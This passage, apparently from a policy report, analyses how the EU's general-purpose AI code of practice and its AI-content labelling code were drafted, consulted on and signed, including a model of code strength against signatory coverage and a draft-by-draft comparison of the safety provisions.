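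An industry chair understands what each measure would cost companies and may persuade competitors to accept it. Having an industry chair can work well for technical details once someone else has set the goals. The process has probably gone wrong if no participating company would have to change anything to comply, or if the draft loses every measure stricter than what the chair's own company already does. Outsiders often cannot see this happening because they receive the text only after the companies have agreed on it.

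Co-chairs from opposing sides, such as a provider's head of safety and a consumer advocate, can block each other's least reasonable proposals and defend the compromise to their own supporters. The co-chairs of the EU AI Code's first working group divided the work by subject and represented no side, so they are not an example of this. Opposing co-chairs may also deadlock, or settle disputes with words like "appropriate" that each side interprets differently. A convener can check whether they agree on what a clause means by asking each of them separately what it would require of a particular company.

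## Running the consultation rounds

Once the convener has chosen the drafters, they take the text through its consultation rounds. Seemingly administrative choices, such as how the organisers phrase questions and set deadlines, can affect whose comments change the text.

### Where influence enters a round

Drafters often publish questions with a draft, and the questions steer the replies. The chairs of the EU's second AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content (the labelling code), published such questions in December 2025. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) asked how to treat content that is hard to mark, such as very short texts, and suggested a threshold as one option. Their final text requires watermarks, hidden signals that software can detect, in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly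 150 English words. Engineers who know how short a text can be before a watermark fails are well placed to answer such a question. But the question assumes that longer texts need watermarks, so anyone who thinks watermarking text is pointless has to raise that unprompted.

Polls narrow the choice further. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs of the EU AI Code used interactive polls in working group meetings. If a poll asks whether outside testers should have ten, twenty or thirty days with a model, the results can't show how many participants think the testers also need access to the model's weights. Few people could raise such a point aloud in meetings. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that each working group had about 300 members and that ten preselected people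 could speak at a meeting.

Most participants depended on written comments. Suppose it takes one person eight working days to read a draft, consult members and write a reply. A company that divides the work among four people can finish in two days, while a charity whose only policy officer spends half the week on AI needs more than three weeks.

After each round, someone has to summarise the replies, and outsiders may never see the summaries. If the convener publishes the comments, participants can answer each other. For example, if a provider writes that a test would take six months, an academic who has run it in two weeks can say so. But companies may leave sensitive details out of public comments, and campaigners may write for the press instead of the drafters. When the Commission announced the second draft of the EU AI Code, it gave the number of comments on the first draft but did not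 attach them.

The convener can also require drafters to explain why they rejected a proposal. American agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office only to aim for a code that takes "due account" of everyone's needs and interests, not to explain rejections. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that comments had led to "substantial changes". Participants can't tell from such a general statement whether the chairs thought their proposal was wrong or only unacceptable to providers.

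Drafters can save a lot of work by grouping submissions by subject instead of answering each one separately. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final EU AI Code, so half a page of reasons for each measure would have come to 20 pages.

### The timetable of the EU AI Code

The drafting took about a year from the opening consultation to the final text.

| Stage | Date of text | Written comments due | Time for comments | Written submissions |
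|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | No draft yet | Before the first draft | | Almost 430 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | More than 1,200 for the second and third drafts together |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | (see above) |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further comments | | |

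The figure for the later drafts is an estimate. The European AI Office told participants that it had received more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts, including 354 on the first.

As a general rule, the AI Office let participants comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Participants had exactly two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the working groups began discussing it only four days after it came out. They had almost twice as long for the second draft, but that period included Christmas and the New Year. The deadline also fell before the groups on companies' internal governance and on copyright were due to discuss the draft on 16 and 17 January, so their members had to send written comments before they could put questions to the chairs.

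The chairs also had little time. They published the second draft three weeks after comments on the first draft closed. To read all 354 submissions, they would have had to read about 17 a day while writing the new draft and presenting the old one to member states and the European Parliament. They spent almost eight weeks on the third draft.

The date of the final text slipped repeatedly. At the opening plenary in September 2024, the European Commission expected to present it in April 2025. In November, the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave the date as May. The code came out 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May.

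### The last stage without a public draft

Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the public did not see another version for 102 days. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused for a while because of criticism of the third draft, and that consultations with providers followed.

Nemitz and Oueslati give the most specific account of the bilateral meetings at which a few leading American companies reportedly saw the latest text. They do not name the companies or give dates. They say the Commission granted this privileged access, so it is unclear whether the chairs attended the meetings or only heard about them from officials.

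Civil society also had some access after the third draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on others' models. Article 19's account confirms that the civil society workshop took place, which contradicts MediaLaws' claim that stakeholders never got such a meeting. However, attending a workshop is much less useful than seeing the current text.

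Lawmakers were also following the drafting. The European Parliament lists meetings of its AI Act working group on 30 April and 17 June, but not whether the drafters attended. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported on 9 July that members of several parties were protesting the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. The code was published the next day, so these members had already seen the final text or knew about the changes.

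One of the protesters, Brando Benifei, had helped negotiate the AI Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes him as saying that providers had "obtained important concessions", but also reports his claim that lawmakers had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. A politician has an obvious reason to claim some success, but his statement suggests that lawmakers as well as companies influenced the text late in the process.

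The official record does not establish who met the drafters. The European Commission gives totals only for the whole process, not for the last stage. Since January 2025, Commission managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so a researcher could check part of what Nemitz and Oueslati wrote, but the rule does not cover the chairs, who were not Commission staff.

The reasons for finishing a text in private support keeping it from everyone outside the drafting team, including companies. Drafters have to settle many connected disputes at once, and every public draft gives each side a chance to reopen the points it lost. Lawyers also need time to check a stable version.

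### Research on whether comments change rules

Most research on consultation comments concerns binding rules. For example, Yackee and Yackee's study of American agencies linked only business comments to changes in the final rules.

Heike Klüver found a different pattern in Europe. *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (2011) covers 56 European Commission policy proposals and about 2,700 interest groups. Klüver used text-analysis software to estimate each group's position from its consultation submissions, then measured whether the policy had moved closer to that position. Whether a group represented business made little difference. Groups did better if they belonged to the larger side in a dispute, and this advantage grew when the subject attracted a lot of attention. If the same holds for codes, groups outside industry lost much of the benefit of their numbers during the drafting of the EU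 AI Code because they wanted different things.

*Presence and Influence in Lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) examines lobbying on the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It covers more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied Congress on the bill or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the rules that followed. The SEC was much more likely to cite organisations in its final rules if they had met its staff or hired its former employees. Citations are a rough measure of influence, since an agency may cite a comment to reject it. Researchers could only do this study because the SEC had explained its decisions in writing. They have no comparable record for the EU AI Code.

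Meeting with drafters does not guarantee influence over the text. In *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), Kevin Young traced banks' attempts to influence Basel II, a set of international standards for how much capital banks must hold. The banks had very good access to the regulators who wrote the standards but often failed to get what they asked for. The drafters of a voluntary code may be easier to influence, because they need companies to sign it, whereas the Basel regulators did not need the banks' signatures.

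### Why a matching change is weak evidence

A change can match a comment without resulting from it, which is a problem for studies of this kind. When hundreds of people comment, almost any change will match what somebody wanted. If 60 participants ask for a stricter clause and 40 ask for a looser one, at least 40 will seem to have succeeded whichever way the clause moves. The drafters may also have planned the change already or heard the same argument from a government.

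Comparing drafts can also miss influence. A company that persuades drafters to leave a measure out of the first draft has had a large effect on the code, but the drafts will show no change. The same is true when a group stops a measure from being weakened.

There were both legal and commercial reasons to loosen the labelling code. The chairs, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made some elements of the first draft voluntary because these went beyond the AI Act. Industry participants also complained of compliance burdens and overly prescriptive rules, according to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*. The drafts alone can't show whether the chairs reached their legal conclusion independently or companies persuaded them of it.

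Distinctive wording is somewhat better evidence of influence. If an unusual phrase appears in one submission and then in the next draft, coincidence is unlikely, although the drafters may have borrowed the phrase for a change they already wanted to make. Drafters could make influence easier to trace by listing their planned changes before they read the comments. Comparing that list with the next draft would at least rule out the changes they had already planned.

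### The EU's labelling code

The labelling code helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to label deepfakes and some published texts on matters of public interest. The AI Office ran the drafting much as it had for the EU AI Code, but on a smaller scale.

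| | EU AI Code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drafters | 13 | 6 |
| Submissions to the opening consultation | Almost 430 | 187 |
| Public drafts before the final text | 3 | 2 |
| Time for written comments | 14, 27 and 19 days | About 5 weeks, then 25 days |
| Time from last comment deadline to final text | 102 days | 72 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025, over two months late | 10 June 2026, on schedule |
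| Time from final text to start of duties | 23 days | 53 days |

The number of participants is unclear. The first draft mentions 187 written submissions, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page gives "over 187 participants". The second draft refers to feedback from hundreds of participants and observers, so the Commission may have confused submissions with participants.

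The process was more open in one respect. After the first meetings in November 2025, the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) included the minutes and a list of participants as public downloads. The European Writers' Council had asked for such a list during the drafting of the EU AI Code but did not get one.

The second draft, published on 5 March 2026, weakened several commitments for providers. Companies that supply AI models to others "will" build marking techniques into the models in the first draft but "are encouraged" to in the second, so the provision now scores 0 on the six-question scale. The chairs made the same change to the provision for a signed certificate that would let users prove a text came from an AI system. They also made fingerprinting, a way of recognising content by comparing it with stored records, optional. For deployers,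 they deleted a classification that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

Not every change went in that direction. The first draft let providers use another company's marking tool if the tool met the code's requirements. The second allowed this only if the tool's maker had joined the code and shown the authorities that the tool complied. The final text drops this condition, though providers remain responsible for the result.

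The most interesting change for external evaluation also came after written comments closed on 30 March. Both the second draft and the final text let a provider use its own marking technique if it can show that the technique works at least as well as those in the code. The second draft required proof from "independently verified benchmarks", which are standard tests that outsiders have checked. The final text, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), instead refers to "recognised" evaluation methods and benchmarks. Until these exist, a provider may rely on documented internal testing, which the authorities can review.

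The drafters faced a real difficulty, since a company cannot pass a test that nobody has developed. But they could have kept the testing partly independent by requiring an outside laboratory to run or observe the company's own tests. The AI Office held a third round of meetings before the final text but did not publish a third draft, so the public had no chance to comment on the new wording.

The final text is clearer about what it requires. It defines "will" as mandatory and "encouraged" and "may" as optional, and it marks whole measures as optional in their headings. The 200-token threshold is also easier to check than the second draft's exemption for "very short text". Parts of this code became more precise but less demanding, as did the copyright provisions of the EU AI Code.

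The Commission and the AI Board have judged the labelling code adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, and so did Meta, which had refused to sign the EU AI Code. The Commission's list has since grown to 95 signatories for that section and 192 for the section for deployers, and some organisations signed both. The duties took effect on 2 August, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

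The labelling code met its timetable with one fewer public draft, but the number of rounds may have had little effect on the timing. The code also had a narrower subject, and the AI Office had run such a process before.

### How many rounds, and how long

An extra round gives a small organisation that missed the first draft another chance to comment. It also lets participants check whether a revision solved the problem they raised. But it gives companies another chance to press for a weaker text, and they can afford to take part in every round. The chairs of the EU AI Code invited comments on "both new and unchanged elements" of the third draft, so a charity that had won a point in November might have had to defend it again in March.

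A convener can limit comments in later rounds to text that has changed, unless someone brings new evidence. This protects gains made by groups with few staff, but it also protects early concessions to companies and mistakes that nobody noticed. The restriction therefore works best when the first round is long enough for everyone to read the whole draft carefully.

Tight deadlines have the clearest effect on who can take part. MediaLaws argues that the schedule of the EU AI Code favoured large organisations and penalised people who could not spend full working days on it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports complaints about the speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge needed to follow it. Small organisations that lack this knowledge would benefit more from an engineer they could consult than from extra time. The chairs published a summary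 and an interactive website with the third draft, which may have helped newcomers find the parts that concerned them.

A slower process can still be unfair to small organisations, because they have to pay staff to follow it for longer and political support for a strict text may fade in the meantime. If the total time is fixed, fewer and longer rounds are probably better for these organisations. With twelve weeks for comments, a convener could hold four rounds of three weeks or two of six. The charity in the earlier example, which needs just over three weeks to reply, would miss all four short deadlines but could meet both longer ones.

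The convener should also send a near-final text to all participants on the same day and allow about a week for comments, limited to errors and unintended effects. A small organisation cannot review everything in a week, but it can check the few provisions it cares about most. Some participants would still try to reopen old disputes, and the drafters would have to refuse them. Chatham House has proposed that the AI Office and the drafters publish a report on how they designed the process, including which meetings should be open or closed. Such a report could also state who saw the EU AI Code between March and July 2025, and when.

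## Getting companies to sign

A company can take part in drafting a voluntary code, win concessions and still refuse to sign it. Drafters therefore consider whether companies will sign as they write. They may soften a measure because a company has threatened to stay out, or omit it from the first draft because they expect such a threat.

### Who has to agree

Some bodies set a formal threshold for approving a code. Many standards organisations decide by consensus, which they usually define as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a chair can set aside an objection that nobody else shares. Other bodies vote, but because the code is voluntary, companies that lose the vote can decline to sign. Voting works best where staying out has serious consequences, for example because an association expels members that reject its code.

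At recent general assemblies of the Forest Stewardship Council, a motion has needed a majority in each of the three chambers, which gives every chamber a veto. Timber companies cannot weaken a standard, and environmental groups cannot tighten one, without majority support in the other's chamber. The rule makes existing standards hard to change, whether they are strict or weak.

Informal thresholds are more common in AI. The AI Act sets no minimum number of signatories for the EU AI Code, and the authorities judged whether the text was adequate, not how many providers would accept it. But if Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all refused to sign, most people would have called the code a failure. This informal threshold gives large companies an unwritten veto. It can be harder to resist than a formal veto because nobody knows which companies are indispensable, so several can act as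 if they are.

The convener or drafter can also make every company's agreement the informal threshold. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the White House accord was one "that the whole industry could come to". Microsoft and Amazon still didn't sign it, so some companies may decline even a text written to be acceptable to all.

In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program". If an agreement needs every significant party's consent, and the parties consider it only on its merits, it will contain only what the least enthusiastic party accepts. The law does not hold if the others can go ahead without that party, or if someone makes a threat, offers a reward or trades a concession on one subject for one on another.

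### A model of strength and coverage

A simple model shows when drafters should accept the least ambitious text and when they should proceed without a reluctant company. In it, five firms share a market, and each will sign any code up to a certain strength on a 10-point scale.

| Firm | Market share | Strictest code it would sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 |
| B | 25% | 6 |
| C | 15% | 7 |
| D | 10% | 8 |
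| E | 10% | 9 |

A code's score is its strength multiplied by its coverage, measured here by market share. The last column shows the scores if a tougher legal backstop raises every firm's limit by 2.

| Strength of the code | Who signs | Coverage | Score | Score with the tougher backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All five | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | B, C, D, E | 60% | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 7 | C, D, E | 35% | 2.45 | 4.2 |
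| 8 | D, E | 20% | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Without the tougher backstop, the weakest text scores highest, and a unanimity rule would produce it. If each firm had one vote and a majority decided, C, D and E could pass a code of strength 7, but A and B would not sign and the score would fall to 2.45. If votes were weighted by market share, a majority could pass a code of strength 6, which would score 3.6. Unanimity does best here only because the most reluctant firm is also the largest.

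The tougher backstop helps more than any of these voting rules. Firm A will now accept a code of strength 6, so all five firms sign it and the score rises from 4.0 to 6.0. It is much harder to know how far a real backstop would raise a company's limit.

The result is very different if the reluctant firm is small. Suppose a firm with 10% of the market accepts a code of strength 3 at most, while all the others accept 7. A code that every firm signs scores 3.0. A code of strength 7 loses the small firm but still covers 90% of the market, so it scores 6.3.

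More generally, suppose everyone would sign a code of strength L, and everyone except one firm with market share s would sign a stricter code of strength H. Letting that firm go raises the score if

(1 − s) × H > L, which is the same as s < 1 − L/H.

In the example with the small firm, L is 3 and H is 7, so it would be worth letting the firm go even if it had half the market. In the first example, L is 4 and H is 6, so the cut-off is a third of the market. Firm A has 40%, so it is worth keeping. If it had 30%, it would not be, because the other firms would score 4.2 without it, which is more than 4.

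In the model, drafters can also limit the effect of bluffing by being prepared to go ahead without a firm. If Firm A claims that it will accept a strength of at most 3.7, drafters who believe it should write a code of that strength, because a code of strength 6 without A would score only 3.6. If A claims a limit of 3.5, they should go ahead without it. A can therefore lower the code's strength by at most 0.4 by exaggerating, provided it knows the drafters are prepared to lose it. If they have told everyone that a code without A is worthless, A can push the text much lower.

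### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that companies that don't sign do nothing. This is roughly right for a pledge with no law behind it, but wrong where the law binds everyone. Suppose the law makes A take measures worth 3 on the scale even if it doesn't sign. A code of strength 6 then scores 3.6 for the four signatories plus 1.2 for A, for a total of 4.8, compared with 4.0 for a code that everyone signs. In this example, the stricter code scores higher whenever A's measures without signing are worth more than 1. Drafters of a code based on a statute can therefore accept losing a large company that drafters of a pure pledge would need to keep.

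The model also measures a company's importance by its market share. But a company with few customers may have the most dangerous AI model, in which case its signature matters far more than its market share implies. The score is the same whether everyone signs a half-strength code or half the market signs a full-strength one. This could be badly wrong for external evaluation, since a test half as thorough might miss a dangerous capability altogether.

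Each firm in the model decides alone, but real companies consider what their rivals do. A company may refuse to pay for a safeguard that its rivals can skip, or it may sign to avoid the embarrassment of being the only one that hasn't. Finally, the model assumes that all signatories comply, which is doubtful given the record of the 2023 White House commitments.

### How providers responded to the EU AI Code

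The European AI Office planned to end the drafting with a closing plenary, where it would present the final text. According to its call, providers could say at this meeting whether they would consider using the code. The call included no similar offer to anyone else. This is understandable, since only providers could sign, but it also shows that the organisers thought it was the providers' approval they needed.

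A provider had to see the text before the closing plenary to object in time to change it. According to IAPP, the members of the European Parliament who protested against the late changes also complained that most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while Parliament was not consulted. If so, the drafters or the Commission could have checked before publication which provisions would deter providers from signing. But the members were repeating a report and did not name the providers.

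Some companies had made their doubts public long before. According to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*, eight digital-sector lobby groups told the Commission in January 2025 that the code would add requirements the Act did not contain. On 4 February, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models. Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction", according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

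On the day the code came out, Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear which companies would sign, or how many. OpenAI soon said it would sign. On 18 July Meta refused. Meta's Joel Kaplan wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Google and Anthropic had not yet stated their positions, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic announced a few days later that it would sign. Google followed on 30 July but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

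Meta and Google made similar complaints in February, but in July Google signed and Meta did not. A company's public complaints are therefore poor evidence of what it will accept. The chairs' later changes may have persuaded Google, or it might have signed the third draft too. Mistral AI also signed the code, although The Decoder lists it among the European companies that had just asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission had declined that request.

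xAI took a middle course on 31 July and accepted only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The company said in its statement that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions overreach. The one chapter it accepted was the one with the most demanding measures for developers of advanced models. Safety measures were not what kept xAI from signing the rest.

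| Provider | How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | How it shows compliance on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and other full signatories | By following the code | By following the code, if it has such a model |
| xAI | By other means | By following the code |
| Meta | By other means | By other means |

The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 companies besides xAI in April 2026 to 21 in a later version. Eight little-known companies, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has been added. All the large signatories remain. The Commission gives no reason on its page for the eight removals. The companies may have withdrawn, or they may have turned out not to develop general-purpose models.

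The code therefore lost a quarter of its full signatories, but its coverage of the most advanced models hardly changed. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* puts the code's coverage at "most of the relevant providers". Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed, although companies in Europe can download and use many of the Chinese developers' models.

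### What signing brings and what others must show

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act, but a provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers.

Companies that don't sign must report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that such companies may get more requests than signatories do for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

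A gap analysis makes the code relevant even to a company that rejected it. Meta can choose a method other than the code's, but it may have to explain why its method is as good. Drafters therefore have some reason to keep a strict measure that one provider refuses to accept, since that provider's method can still be compared with it. The effect is weaker than that of a signature because the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, and Meta can argue that the strict measure goes beyond the Act.

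Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry questioned whether the code is really voluntary, because signatories that fell short could count on support instead of penalties. Their objection is partly right. Refusing to sign adds no legal duty, but a company that disagreed with the code on principle had to do without that support in the first year.

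The difference has probably narrowed since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the requests from their side. His account suggests that the code has become the normal standard for all providers, though the Commission has not made it binding on all of them.

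Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, joined by some lawmakers and researchers, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. If they are right, the AI Office can't safely give signatories lighter treatment until it is able to check their claims.

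Meta's position will test the alternative route. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches the leading models on coding and professional work. If the model is as capable as Meta says, it very likely counts as a model with systemic risk, and Meta would have the full set of duties in the EU whether or not it published the weights. Constantin argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) that Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights, because the Act exempts free and open models from some documentation. But that exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

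### Signing by chapter

Companies could sign the EU AI Code chapter by chapter, so the drafters did not have to weaken the copyright chapter to get xAI to sign the safety chapter. This option also lets a convener see which chapters a company objects to, which would be unclear if the company refused the whole code.

But separate chapters make it harder to trade concessions across subjects, which is one of the ways around Underdal's law. Suppose a provider dislikes external evaluation but badly wants simpler copyright rules. It might accept both if the only alternative were neither, but if it can sign the copyright chapter alone, it gets the simpler rules without accepting evaluation. Conveners should therefore separate subjects that have little to do with each other, but keep each burden in the same chapter as the benefit that makes companies willing to accept it.

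How small a part of a code companies can refuse also matters. A company can sign either section of the EU's labelling code, but it has to accept every commitment in that section, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. The EU disinformation code, by contrast, let platforms withdraw from single measures. If companies can choose measure by measure, few will probably accept the expensive ones, and readers will learn very little from the list of signatories.

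A company's existing practice can also affect its decision to sign. Meta signed the labelling code's section for providers a year after it refused the EU AI Code. Reinisch (2026), who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, explains in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had been working on labels for AI-made content since February 2024 and was developing technical standards with other companies. Reinisch also warned against a growing number of labels that would overwhelm people. Meta may have found this code easier to sign because it had already done much of the work. The changes between drafts may also have persuaded Meta, or it may have wanted to avoid an awkward second refusal.

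### Minimum participation

Under a minimum participation clause, a code takes effect only when enough companies have signed. This helps when companies would accept a strict text but fear rivals will undercut them. Suppose firms B to E in the model would accept strength 6, but only if at least half the market is bound by it. Each might wait for the others to sign. If the code takes effect only once firms with 50% of the market have signed, each can sign without risk, and their combined 60% share is enough to bring the code into effect.

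The level of the threshold determines who has a veto. With a threshold of 50%, the four firms can go ahead without A, but with a threshold of 70% they cannot. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had this problem. It needed ratification by countries that accounted for 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36%, decided to stay out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, after using its position to bargain with the EU over other matters.

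The EU AI Code has no clause that delays it until enough companies sign. It needs one less than a pledge with no law behind it does, because providers that don't sign the Code still have legal duties. For such a pledge, the clause could keep the more cautious companies from being the only ones paying for safeguards. The convener should set the threshold just below the combined share of the companies that seem willing, so that no single reluctant company can block the code. The convener also has to choose how to measure that share. A threshold based on revenue could let a code take effect without a small company that trains one of the most powerful models, so a count of the leading developers might be better for safety measures.

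The labelling code used another kind of condition. Companies signed before the Commission and the AI Board had finished assessing the text, but their signatures counted only if the assessment was positive. This let them commit early without the risk of following a code that turned out to have no legal value.

### Entry into force in stages

Companies may accept a strict measure more easily if they have time to prepare for it. The EU AI Code was tied to such a timetable. The first possible fines come a year after the AI Act's duties start, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, according to the European Commission. The Commission cites cybersecurity as a measure that might take signatories some time, where a company may have to rebuild its systems.

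Delaying a measure is often a better concession than weakening its text. Drafters can give a company the nine months it needs to arrange outside testing and still keep the duty to test in the code. If they write "where appropriate" instead, the company may never have to arrange it. Delays do have drawbacks in AI, because several generations of models can come out within a year, and a company may use the time to lobby for changes. A fixed date for each measure at least makes it clear when the extra time has run out.

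Signatories of the EU AI Code can also withdraw at any time, including after the easy period ends. When the AI Office updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company that signed in 2025 can refuse a stricter version later. The Commission has not explained how it will treat a company that wants to keep following the old version. If that company kept all the advantages of signing, the drafters of the update would struggle to get it to accept stricter terms.

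## Worked example: what happened to the safety provisions of the EU AI Code

Some safety measures in the EU AI Code became firmer during drafting, while others shrank to an example or a phrase in the preamble. The chairs' notes in the second draft often record who asked for a change.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had little detail and included many open questions for participants. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final safety rules in ten commitments and four appendices. For the third draft, the table below mostly quotes the headline commitments. The chairs supplemented these with a separate document of detailed measures. "RAND SL3" is the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND.

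| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Required in cases set out in a decision tree | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions |
| Outside testing after release | "as appropriate" | Access and a "safe harbour" for testers | "facilitating exploratory" assessments | "adequate free access" for evaluators |
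| Large-scale discrimination | "will treat" as a systemic risk | "commit to treating" as a systemic risk | Optional | An example to "draw upon" |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | "may identify" | "commit to considering" | Optional | Examples to "draw upon" |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Nearly 50 for safety | None | None |
| Review of the company's safety framework | "annual" | "every six months" | Interval left to the detailed measures | "every 12 months", or sooner after major changes |
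| Decision to stop | Describe conditions for "not proceeding" | Describe conditions for "not proceeding" | Risk results "inform the decision" | "will only proceed" if risks are acceptable |
| Incident reporting | "without undue delay", including near-misses | "without undue delay"; near-misses encouraged | "without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | "appropriate" protections | Channels and protections under an EU directive | "not retaliating against any worker" | Non-retaliation as an example of good culture |
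| Minimum security | Company describes its measures | "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | Company sets a goal that covers listed attackers |
| Research on stronger security | None | "encouraged" | "achieve higher security goals" | None |
| Sharing tools and best practice | "will strive" to share | "commit to making" them accessible | No headline commitment | "recognise the advantages" |
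| Publication of frameworks and model reports | Publish, with redactions | Publish "at a minimum" | "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |

### External evaluation

The first draft required independent testing before release but did not specify how much was enough. According to the chairs' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some participants then asked for stricter rules, while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few established evaluators and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared it would become a system of official approval before release.

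The chairs responded with a decision tree. In effect, a provider needed an outside assessor for each systemic risk unless it had enough expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why. To ease fears of an approval system, the chairs made the results due only at release and let providers disagree with their assessors, as long as they recorded the disagreement.

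The third draft made outside assessment the general rule, with an exception for models that were "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, thought the draft's safeguards were considerably weaker overall than those of the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. That month, the think tank interface (2025) wrote that mandatory assessment before release was still "fiercely contested" and argued for strict requirements.

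The final text kept external evaluation, in Appendix 3.5. The first exemption from it is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it. The company must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so in practice it will usually have to use one of its own models. The second draft would have let it use a rival's model on the EU market as the reference.

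This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship. It may still have a loophole, because a model that qualifies can apparently become the reference for the next one once the company has completed the rest of its risk assessment and reported to the AI Office. Several small increases in capability could then add up without any outside test. The rule against material increases in risk limits this, but the company is the first to judge what is material.

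The second exemption is for a provider that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than the second draft, which required only an explanation. But the provider still decides which applicants are qualified, so a company that dislikes outside testing could reject suitable ones. The AI Office can check the provider's reasons in the model report, which each provider must submit about a new model.

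The final duty is narrower in one respect. The third draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text requires only the evaluations. An outside team might therefore test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without judging whether the company's overall estimate of the danger is sound.

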